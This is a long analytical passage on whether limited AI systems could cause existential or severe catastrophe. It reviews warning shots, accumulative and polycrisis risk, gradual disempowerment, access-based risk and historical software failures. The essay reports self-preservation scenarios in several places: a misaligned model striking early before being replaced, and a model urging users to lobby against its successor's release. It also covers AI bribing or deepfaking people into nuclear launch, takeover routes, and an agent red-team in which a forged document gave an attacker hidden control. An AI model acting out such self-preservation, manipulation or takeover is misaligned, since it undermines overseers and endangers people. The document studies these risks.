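- On August 26, OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was on hold.
- On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence.
- On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

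Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* called the employees' letter a major landmark for groups including MIRI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to deal with models that escape their safeguards.

Other people responded by promoting more AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares had feared. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explains that the alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face could not use leading American models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. Over 100 companies signed a non-binding pledge on defence against AI-driven cyberattacks. According to MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026),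 journalists asked likely 2028 US presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to halt development, and about half did not answer and none endorsed it.

This was a larger response than the shrug that Yudkowsky and Soares described a year earlier, and it followed an event in which nobody died. Still, most of it was letters, proposals and pledges. People can also take a near miss as reassurance. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives the example of the Cold War, when commanders came close to launching nuclear weapons several times. Some people conclude that the danger was extreme, and others that it was exaggerated, since no war followed.

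### When accidents lead to better protection

Uneven capabilities are one reason to expect partial failures before a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives another reason, which is that companies often retrain and replace their models. A misaligned model that expected its developers to change its aims soon would have a reason to act early, even if it were unlikely to succeed. The essay also acknowledges that a model confident of passing its aims to its successors could wait. The essay's argument from slower progress looks weaker now, given METR's latest figures.

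The essay also argues that a visible failure makes regulation easier. Governments are bad at acting on forecasts of unfamiliar dangers, but after an incident, campaigners can ask them to respond to something that has already happened. Aviation is the standard example. In the United States, investigators study every airplane crash in great detail, and the Federal Aviation Administration keeps fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours.

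Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite aviation, along with the 1967 fire that killed Apollo 1's three crew members. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They traced the fire's probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't trace failures this way because nobody understands a model's workings well enough to find the equivalent of the damaged wire. Developers instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

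This objection is strong against the hope that companies will repair AI as engineers repair aircraft. It is weaker against the hope that governments will restrict AI, because a government can ground a fleet before anyone knows why the planes are crashing. Aviation regulators could also learn from many separate crashes, none of which threatened everyone. Harm from limited AI systems could follow that pattern, with each accident making the next less likely, but the first attack by a system capable of takeover could not, because it would threaten everyone.

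*Warning shots*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that governments might act on AI without a disaster first. Politicians could usually wait for an accident before acting, it says, because their own lives were not at risk. AI threatens them too, so they might treat it as they would a possible war. The essay's main precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. A commenter doubted that abstract predictions would move people to act, arguing that most people change their minds only after something visceral.

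Another problem with the nuclear precedent is that governments that recognised the bomb's power early raced to build it, and later American and Soviet proposals for disarmament failed. The Soviet satellite Sputnik had a similar effect. By 1959, two years after its launch, the United States had tripled the budget of its National Science Foundation, according to another essay, *Warning shots*. In both cases, taking the new technology seriously led governments to develop more of it.

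Governments may also use a shock to carry out plans they already had. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the organisers of the September 11, 2001 attacks were based mainly in Afghanistan, but the United States responded partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which some American officials had already wanted to do. They think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, even if the AI responsible was far from superintelligent, provided that officials in several countries already had such a ban ready.

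## The view that limited systems can still lead to existential catastrophe

An AI system too limited to cause human extinction on its own could still lead to an existential catastrophe, depending on how people and institutions respond to its use. For example, an assassin with a pistol killed only two people in Sarajevo in 1914, but the shooting contributed to millions of deaths because Europe's governments responded by going to war.

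The same distinction applies to AI. A system can cause extinction by doing the killing itself, or contribute to it by making people more likely to die out in some other way. Several researchers argue that a limited system could contribute to extinction, or help bring about a collapse or a tyranny from which humanity never recovers.

### Small disruptions and a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual hypothetical example is an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and seizes the world's resources to do it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems cause smaller disruptions over years. These weaken society's ability to absorb shocks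 and recover, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

A superintelligence could affect almost every part of society at once, whereas each system in the accumulative case affects only some parts, such as financial markets or the news. The damage spreads because those parts depend on each other. Kasirzadeh describes this with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. A small disturbance, such as a trading error, causes other automated traders to react, and their reactions provoke more. Eventually the market may cross a threshold at which one more small disturbance produces a sudden, large change.

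Politics can have similar loops. A government uses AI to watch its citizens, the citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each round. The AI doesn't need aims of its own for this to happen.

Resilience can also fall while everything seems to be going well. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, quotes a specialist in food and water security who warns that relying too heavily on any one technique makes farming less resilient. If every farm in a region followed the same AI system's advice about what to plant, harvests might improve each year until a disease struck the one crop they all grew.

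Kasirzadeh's main scenario takes place in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then AI-generated falsehoods have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent of people control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Society still functions, but the next shock is much worse than it would have been in 2025:

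1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, which were already unstable, collapse, and people riot.
3. Years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful, which hinders attempts to restore order.
4. AI systems with minor faults make worse errors in the chaos, and the failures spread to healthcare and communications.
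5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI provides the falsehoods, the hacking ability and the faulty automation, while people riot, refuse to cooperate and go to war. She addresses irreversibility only at the end, where she concludes that so many failures at once could make the collapse permanent. She doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

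She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to last. Supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic, and the connections that spread a crisis also let less damaged regions send help.

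### Polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of interacting crises that together do more harm than they would separately. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes how AI might lead to one. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world at first, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. In this scenario, AI still comes to match or beat people at many tasks.

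The harms in this account include cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Some would be modest alone. For example, the WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, which is well below the billion-dollar mark for severe harm. Bales argues that such harms could add up to more than their sum because each can reduce society's ability to deal with the others:

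- Inequality can leave ambitious people shut out of the elite, and they may turn an angry public against the government.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people who have private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix the public services that everyone else relies on.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

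Bales then describes three routes to a permanent catastrophe. A small group might use surveillance and automated armies to gain power that nobody can take back. Companies and governments might hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until AI systems run most of society, pursuing targets, such as economic output, that only roughly match what people want. Or an AI system might take over, which would be easier if society were already failing.

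If people have already put AI in charge of most institutions, a system needs less ability to seize the rest. Bales mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered much of South America more easily than North America because power was more concentrated in the South, so a single strike could capture a lot of it. A model too limited to take over today's world might therefore be able to take over a weakened one, as Gruetzemacher's point about defences implies.

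Bales calls all three routes speculative, and claims only that they are plausible enough to investigate.

### Disempowerment without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to existential catastrophe that needs no cyberattack, war or power-seeking AI. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Labour has received about 60 percent of national income in the United States for over a century.

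If AI does the work that institutions now need people to do, and does it better and more cheaply, institutions will no longer need people and may stop serving them. Oil revenue has a similar effect in some states, where it makes governments less dependent on their citizens and so able to ignore them more easily. Even a dictator currently needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, but automated forces would remove that check.

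Competition drives the process, and each step can make sense to whoever takes it. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human generals fears losing a war.

Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. Those people can still pay their bills, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, the companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

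Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs, which could end in extinction. Disempowerment becomes irreversible when people can no longer change course, because strikes, tax revolts and uprisings work only against institutions that need people. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement was that the chance of extinction after such a gradual handover is 50 percent. Other researchers would put it far lower.

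This account only partly fits the idea of a limited system. It depends on AI that can replace people in almost every role, including decision-making, and a large group of such systems might be able to take over if they tried. The argument therefore supports the view that an existential catastrophe doesn't require hostile AI, but it gives much less support to the view that weak AI would be enough.

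Prevention is also awkward in this case. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that the hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work, which most people want. Governments would therefore have to manage how society uses it and make sure people can still support themselves.

Evidence about today's chatbots has limited relevance to this view. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes the situational disempowerment of individual users from the permanent, structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Situational disempowerment need not last, because a person who lets a chatbot make one decision can still make the next one alone.

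### Weaker AI and the people who supply the rest

*Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, a post by yrimon on the forum LessWrong, argues that weaker general AI is the nearer danger. Long before an AI could outsmart all of humanity, it might be able to bribe the right people into starting a nuclear war. The post therefore calls for holding less intelligent systems to a stricter safety standard than people have proposed for superintelligence.

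Like *Preparing for a warning shot*, the post says an AI might act early for fear of being replaced. In a mild version, a model urges all its users to lobby politicians against the release of the next model. A commenter doubted this, and thought an AI assistant might well help build its successor even if it wasn't sure its aims would survive.

In the nuclear case, the AI persuades people to launch the weapons. titotal expected premature attacks by AI to fail, but a failed takeover could still start a war. The damage would be permanent only if the survivors could not recover. The post's account of an AI takeover relies on a much stronger system, an AI that first improves itself into a superintelligence. Nuclear war is the post's only clear example of how a weak system might end humanity.

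Another commenter suggested that an AI could use deepfakes to trick a missile crew into firing, but added that it wouldn't want to kill everyone until robots could maintain the infrastructure it needed. That dependence gives a competent AI a reason to hold back, but it offers less protection against one that misjudges how far a war would spread.

A person could also do the planning that a limited system can't. Joseph Carlsmith's work on AI takeover focuses on systems that have advanced abilities, make their own plans and understand what they would gain from power. But the head of an intelligence agency could make the plans and direct an AI with no aims of its own to break into foreign governments' networks, spread propaganda and sabotage rivals. The Stuxnet worm is a small-scale example of software carrying out a strategy that people had devised, in this case to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

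Such a person might gain power over most of humanity, and the catastrophe would be existential if nobody could ever take that power back. That condition is hard to meet, because rulers die and their allies betray them. One person can also direct only so many systems at once. The AI would not need to plan, but it would still need extraordinary abilities in several fields.

Extinction doesn't always require intelligence. In a 2023 essay for Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the example of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago. Plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause a mass extinction of three quarters of all species, many of them likely more intelligent than plants.

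The essay uses this example against the idea that a superintelligence would naturally wipe out humans because it was smarter. The example also counts against the idea that only a superintelligence could do so, but it doesn't show that AI could do what plants did. Plants altered the air and water that other species lived in, and no animal understood the change or could do anything about it. Richards and colleagues argue that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI currently does none of these. People still supply its electricity and chips, and can withhold them. Richards and colleagues do think AI could accidentally contribute to millions of deaths, for example if a country let it launch nuclear weapons, and that this is more likely with a flawed system than a superintelligent one.

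### Whether shocks add up or prompt repair

The accumulative and polycrisis accounts depend on damage building up faster than people repair it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster with little opposition. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes them less likely to all fail in the same way.

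This objection is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, although its overall trend is towards greater fragility. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolts and argue that a government with enough AI could predict and stop them. Resistance also doesn't necessarily repair the damage. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since escaping earlier technological traps doesn't guarantee that societies will escape this one.

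The philosopher Vredenburgh gives a reason why repair might not begin in time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so its difficulties didn't lead to stricter rules, and the lending hid how fragile the banks had become as a group. If AI weakens institutions in the same way, the small accidents that might have served as warnings won't look serious until it is too late.

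The financial crisis is a good example of hidden fragility, but the world recovered from it. After the crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

Bales concedes that dramatic accidents could lead to careful regulation, and that a polycrisis could make people warier of a takeover. Bales doubts that these effects would make up for society's reduced ability to act, but deliberately focuses on cases that go badly, so the paper can't settle how often they would.

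Whether a society survives a shock can depend heavily on the balance between ongoing harm and repair. In a simple invented model, a society can absorb 100 units of damage before it collapses. Each year, AI-related harms use up 10 units of this capacity and repairs restore some of it. At full capacity, the society would survive a sudden shock of 40 units.

| Units restored each year | Capacity after 10 years | When a 40-unit shock would cause collapse |
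|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | Never |
| 9 | 90 | After 60 years |
| 8 | 80 | After 30 years |
| 9.8 at first, then 0.2 less each year | 89 | After 24 years |

In the last row, the damage also weakens society's ability to make repairs, as Bales expects. After ten years this society looks almost the same as the one in the second row, but it becomes vulnerable 36 years sooner. If people responded to the early damage by raising repairs to 10 units, neither society would decline any further.

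### Telling a collapse from a run of crises

Someone who lived through ten years of AI-related crises would find it hard to know which row of the table described their situation. They could look at how society copes with similar shocks over time. If cyberattacks of about the same size cause longer and longer blackouts, resilience is probably falling, whereas if the blackouts get shorter, people are learning from them.

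Researchers don't yet have good ways to measure this across a whole society. Kasirzadeh lists identifying dangerous thresholds among the main unsolved problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that people might not notice it until they had given up authority. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from everyday use are harder to recognise and attribute, but that this doesn't make them less important. But if the accumulative hypothesis predicts nothing unusual until the final collapse, any run of recoverable crises will seem to fit it.

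Clear evidence that resilience is falling would support only what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the weaker claim, that AI could cause severe disruption. Anyone arguing that AI could cause existential catastrophe also has to explain what would keep blocking recovery.

The case that the harm would be permanent is stronger for concentrated power and gradual disempowerment than for accumulative collapse. In the first two accounts, rulers or institutions that no longer need most people continue to hold power, and they can use AI to keep it. The account of accumulative collapse has no similar explanation for why the harm would last, and a collapse that destroyed power grids would also shut down many of the AI systems that had contributed to it.

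### How much of the blame belongs to AI

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the attackers, the grid operators and the generals all share responsibility for the outcome with AI. A common test of whether something caused a catastrophe is whether the catastrophe would have happened without it. If the catastrophe required both an AI-assisted cyberattack and a badly protected grid, both count as causes under this test, but the test doesn't show which mattered more.

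Another approach is to ask how much AI changes the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war in some decade is 1 percent without AI and 1.5 percent with it, and that AI prevents no wars. AI then adds half a percentage point. If a war did happen, there would be a one in three chance that it would not have happened without AI, and historians might never find out whether that was the case.

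Measuring the change also avoids counting too many things as contributors. Electricity and the internet would also contribute to the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, since the attack couldn't happen without them. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) relies on the accumulative hypothesis to argue that harm to workers deserves attention alongside catastrophic risks, because inequality and polarisation could set off a larger breakdown. That is a good reason to study the connection, but it leaves open how much a million lost jobs would raise the chance of a breakdown.

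Vredenburgh uses the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk to question a hopeful argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They list several ways humanity might survive AI, including one where technical limits stop it from becoming powerful enough to destroy us. Vredenburgh replies that such limits wouldn't remove accumulative risk, because widespread use of the AI that already existed could go on weakening institutions.

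Regulators would also struggle to apply the precautionary principle, under which they should, roughly, avoid policies that carry a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that the result depends on whether they apply it to one decision or many. Suppose 1,000 separate uses of AI each add a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe. Together they create a risk of about 9.5 percent, which would justify great caution. But a regulator who considered them one at a time, and saw a large benefit and a tiny risk in each, could reasonably approve all 1,000.

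## The view that harm depends more on where a system is used than on its capability

A regulator judging 1,000 uses of AI would find that a few mattered far more than the rest. Almost everyone would accept that how much a use matters depends partly on what the system controls.

The stronger version of this view holds that what a system controls is a better predictor of severe harm than how capable it is. If so, a crude program with authority over a country's welfare payments could be more dangerous than a much more capable one that can only answer questions.

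### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some settings turn small faults into disasters. He began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse.

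Perrow called accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems "normal" because he thought the systems' design made them inevitable, even if they were rare. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the operators don't expect and often can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly causes the next, leaving little slack or time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee most of the ways it might fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents, since each one adds more parts that can interact.

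Other researchers pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where well-trained crews run complex, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents. Perrow's theory is therefore more useful for identifying dangerous settings than for predicting how often they will fail.

In the stock market, a short pause can limit the harm from automated trading. During the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, automated trading helped push US share prices down by more than 5 percent within minutes. According to the regulators' joint report, a futures exchange's safety mechanism then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon recovered most of the fall. The pause gave buyers time to return without making the trading programs any more intelligent.

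In *AI does not know what it doesn't know*, Nageswaran applies Perrow's theory to AI agents. The column describes an experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking agents that had real email accounts, lasting memory and the power to run commands on a computer. They documented 11 successful attacks. The agents disclosed medical records and wiped email servers, and a forged policy document gave one attacker hidden control across several sessions. A model that could only produce text could not have wiped a server. The researchers were trying to cause failures, so the experiment doesn't show how often such agents would fail in ordinary use.

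### Controlling access instead of capability

Drawing on Perrow, Stix and colleagues define a "high-stakes" setting as one where a malfunction is likely to have severe effects and, because of complexity or a short time to respond, to set off further failures. The definition depends on the task as well as the place. A military system that only scans and transcribes old documents is not in a high-stakes setting, but one that helps to select targets is. Stix and colleagues also count critical infrastructure and AI research as high-stakes settings, the latter because AI that speeds up AI research might lead to very rapid gains in capability.

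People who hold this view focus on the setting mostly for practical reasons. Researchers don't agree on which abilities an AI system would need to escape human control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. Officials can't easily regulate a threshold nobody has identified, but they can check whether an agent can open cloud-computing accounts and grant itself more access.

Stix and colleagues therefore recommend giving each system only the affordances and permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that monitors social media needs to read posts, but it may not need permission to publish them. They would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. These recommendations are sensible even if capability matters more, so they aren't much evidence for the stronger version of the view.

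In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that debates about AI pay too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

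On this view, growing capability leads to a loss of control only if it first leads to power. Researchers who worry about superintelligence generally doubt that anyone could stop a very capable system from acquiring power, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor have more faith in withholding power. They would borrow methods from older engineering fields, such as circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a safety limit. They have less faith in requiring a person to approve every decision, because the person tends to start approving everything without scrutiny, or a competitor gains an advantage by dropping the requirement.

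Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to extend trust gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. They think the market rewards caution too. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind.

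Medicine provides an example of weak AI with limited authority. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alerts. One reason was that the tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help give an early warning. Doctors could ignore the tool because it only gave advice. The same errors would have been much more dangerous if it had controlled treatment.

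Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and an unusual kind of competition. This is a serious gap in assessing the worst harm that limited systems could do, since armed forces control the most destructive machines.

### Five software failures

People have given software authority over important things for decades, so there is a record to test these ideas against. The five programs below are well documented, and all were far less capable than a modern AI model.

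| Program | What it did | What it had access to | Deaths or losses | How long it ran | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's trading software (2012) | Made millions of unintended trades | US stock markets and the firm's own money | About $460 million | 45 minutes | Staff shut it down |
| Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software (2018–19) | Pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading | Part of the aircraft's tail | 346 deaths, and about $20 billion in costs to Boeing | Minutes on each fatal flight, and 22 months in service | Regulators grounded the aircraft |
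| Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015–19) | Calculated welfare debts from average income | Tax and welfare records, and the debt-collection system | About A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, and suicides that families linked to the scheme | More than four years | A legal challenge |
| NotPetya worm (2017) | Scrambled data beyond recovery and copied itself | Company networks | About $10 billion | Mostly within a day | It ran out of machines it could reach |
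| CrowdStrike update (2024) | Crashed the computers it was meant to protect | The core of Windows | At least $5.4 billion | 78 minutes, followed by days of repairs | The company withdrew it, and technicians repaired the machines |

The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced Knight Capital's loss to one server. A technician had copied new trading code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new instructions switched it back on. The function was supposed to send orders until it had filled a customer's request, but Knight had since moved the code that kept count, so it kept sending orders after the request was filled. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades.

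The accident fits Perrow's theory closely. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody recognised them as warnings. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too.

The Boeing software, known as MCAS, was meant to make flying safer. It lowered the nose when the aircraft was climbing too steeply, but it relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the software kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots pulled it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar fault in March 2019. Indonesia's accident investigators and a committee of the US House of Representatives criticised the reliance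 on one sensor and Boeing's failure to tell pilots about the software.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut the electric power to the part of the tail that the software was moving, and landed safely. Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors and to stop pushing the nose down repeatedly. A slightly more capable program would therefore have been much safer. When a program already controls something vital, making it slightly more capable can save lives.

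Robodebt needed only simple arithmetic. The government divided a person's income for a year by 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits in the second half. The calculation would spread the income over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and treat the student as having hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits.

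The student then had to prove that the debt was wrong. Staff had previously checked such cases, but the scheme removed most of that work so that the government could pursue far more people. The government claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that using averages this way would be unlawful unless the law changed. The government stopped the practice in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case.

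NotPetya was a deliberate attack, which the American and British governments blamed on Russian military intelligence. The attackers hid the worm in an update to accounting software used across Ukraine. It spread through company networks using stolen passwords and a hacking technique leaked from the US National Security Agency. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. It recovered a crucial set of network records only because a power cut had disconnected its office in Ghana before the worm arrived. The White House estimated the total damage from the attack at $10 billion.

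Skilled people planned the attack and wrote the worm's code; the worm itself did not plan anything. The attack is good evidence that a destructive program doesn't need to be intelligent once it has access, but weaker evidence that nobody needs to be intelligent to get that access.

CrowdStrike sells security software that has deep access to its customers' computers so that it can detect attacks. In July 2024 it sent out an update that required 21 pieces of information from a program that supplied only 20. The program looked for the missing one in memory it wasn't allowed to read, and Windows crashed on 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The insurance-analysis firm Parametrix put the direct losses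 of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

Of these cases, the 737 MAX, NotPetya and CrowdStrike clearly count as severe harm. Knight does not, because its loss was less than half of the billion-dollar threshold. Robodebt is borderline, because the government collected less than half of the money it unlawfully claimed.

How long each program ran depended heavily on whether those with the authority to shut it off were losing money from its mistakes. Knight was losing about $10 million of its own money a minute, so it had a strong reason to stop. Robodebt appeared to be saving the Australian government money, and the people it harmed had little influence, so the government kept it running for years after they began to complain.

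These cases complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that systems must earn trust before they gain authority. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail, but the safety assessment it gave regulators still described the weaker version. CrowdStrike had earned its customers' trust with years of successful updates, but a new one still failed everywhere at once. Narayanan and Kapoor do recognise the danger of one product being almost everywhere. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay considers an AI agent that controls nearly every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They see this mainly as a reason to prevent such concentrated control.

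### The false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Within minutes it reported four more. The system used satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines, and it had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missiles. No other ordinary software failure has come so close to causing harm on a far larger scale. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1979 that a large Soviet attack could kill 70 million to 160 million Americans, not counting deaths in the Soviet Union from the response.

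The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he reported that it was false. He later admitted that he had not been certain, but explained that an American surprise attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had detected nothing.

Petrov used information that the warning system did not take into account. The system could report what its satellites had detected, but it had no way to check whether an attack was plausible. Other information matters because most alarms can be false even when a system detects nearly every real attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a surprise attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any given night, and that the system detects 99 percent of real attacks but raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 nights. Over 100,000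 nights, there would be about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm would have only about a 1 percent chance of being real.

It is hard to say how close the world came to war. Petrov could not launch missiles. If he had called the alarm genuine, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide what to do, and the ground radars would soon have contradicted him. But the leaders would have had only minutes to decide, and relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier. Most of what outsiders know about that night comes from interviews with Petrov and one of his commanders years later, so some details may be inaccurate.

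People can also make matters worse, as Knight's engineers did, and as Australian officials did when they kept Robodebt going despite legal advice. Human review is much weaker protection if the reviewer has learned to trust the machine or has only seconds to decide. Petrov had technical knowledge of the system, several minutes to think and good reason to doubt its warning. An officer who had seen the system give many correct warnings might have believed the next one.

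The most important fact about the Soviet system may be that it could not launch missiles on its own. If its designers had connected it directly to the missiles, the same faulty reading could have started a nuclear war. Connecting it would have taken very little extra software and would not have required a more intelligent system.

### How far the record reaches

The five failures show that software can kill hundreds of people or cost billions of dollars without being intelligent. They strongly support the claim that limited systems can do severe harm, because they actually happened. They also count against the idea that a system below some level of capability is safe to put in charge of anything.

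However, none of the five came near a global catastrophe. Ten million deaths is about 29,000 times the number killed in the two 737 MAX crashes, and $10 trillion is a thousand times the estimated cost of NotPetya. Even a much larger version of the CrowdStrike failure, which affected less than 1 percent of Windows computers, might have fallen short. If it had affected all of them and the cost had risen in proportion, the total would have been about $540 billion.

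That figure could be much too high, because CrowdStrike's customers included many of the organisations whose computers matter most. It could also be much too low, because in 2024 airlines could rebook some passengers on competitors that were still flying and hospitals could send patients elsewhere, which would have been impossible if every company's computers had failed together.

The programs also had limits that an AI system might not share. Each could do only one kind of damage. MCAS could crash only the aircraft it was installed on, and NotPetya could spread only to computers it could reach. None of them acted to stop people from switching it off. Investigators could also read the code and find the fault.

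Five famous failures can't show how often software causes severe harm, since nobody compiles a similar list of the programs that worked. The absence of a global catastrophe is also limited reassurance because, as far as anyone outside the relevant governments knows, countries have not let their warning systems launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. Past software failures are little guide to what would happen if they did.

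MCAS, Robodebt and the others were not AI in the usual modern sense, because they followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data. They are still relevant because the damage came through their access, and an AI model that replaced one of them would need similar access to do the same job. The model might detect that two sensors disagreed, or that a student had been unemployed for half the year. It might also fail in ways that are harder to predict. Stix and colleagues describe early GPT models that responded bizarrely to a rare string of letters. When someone asked what the string referred to, the model responded with an explanation of the word "distribute".

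For this reason, Stix and colleagues argue that solving misalignment would not remove the danger. A system with perfectly good aims could still malfunction. They think society would be highly unlikely to avoid a disaster forever if people gave very capable systems enough access to cause one, and they describe each new deployment as a roll of the dice.

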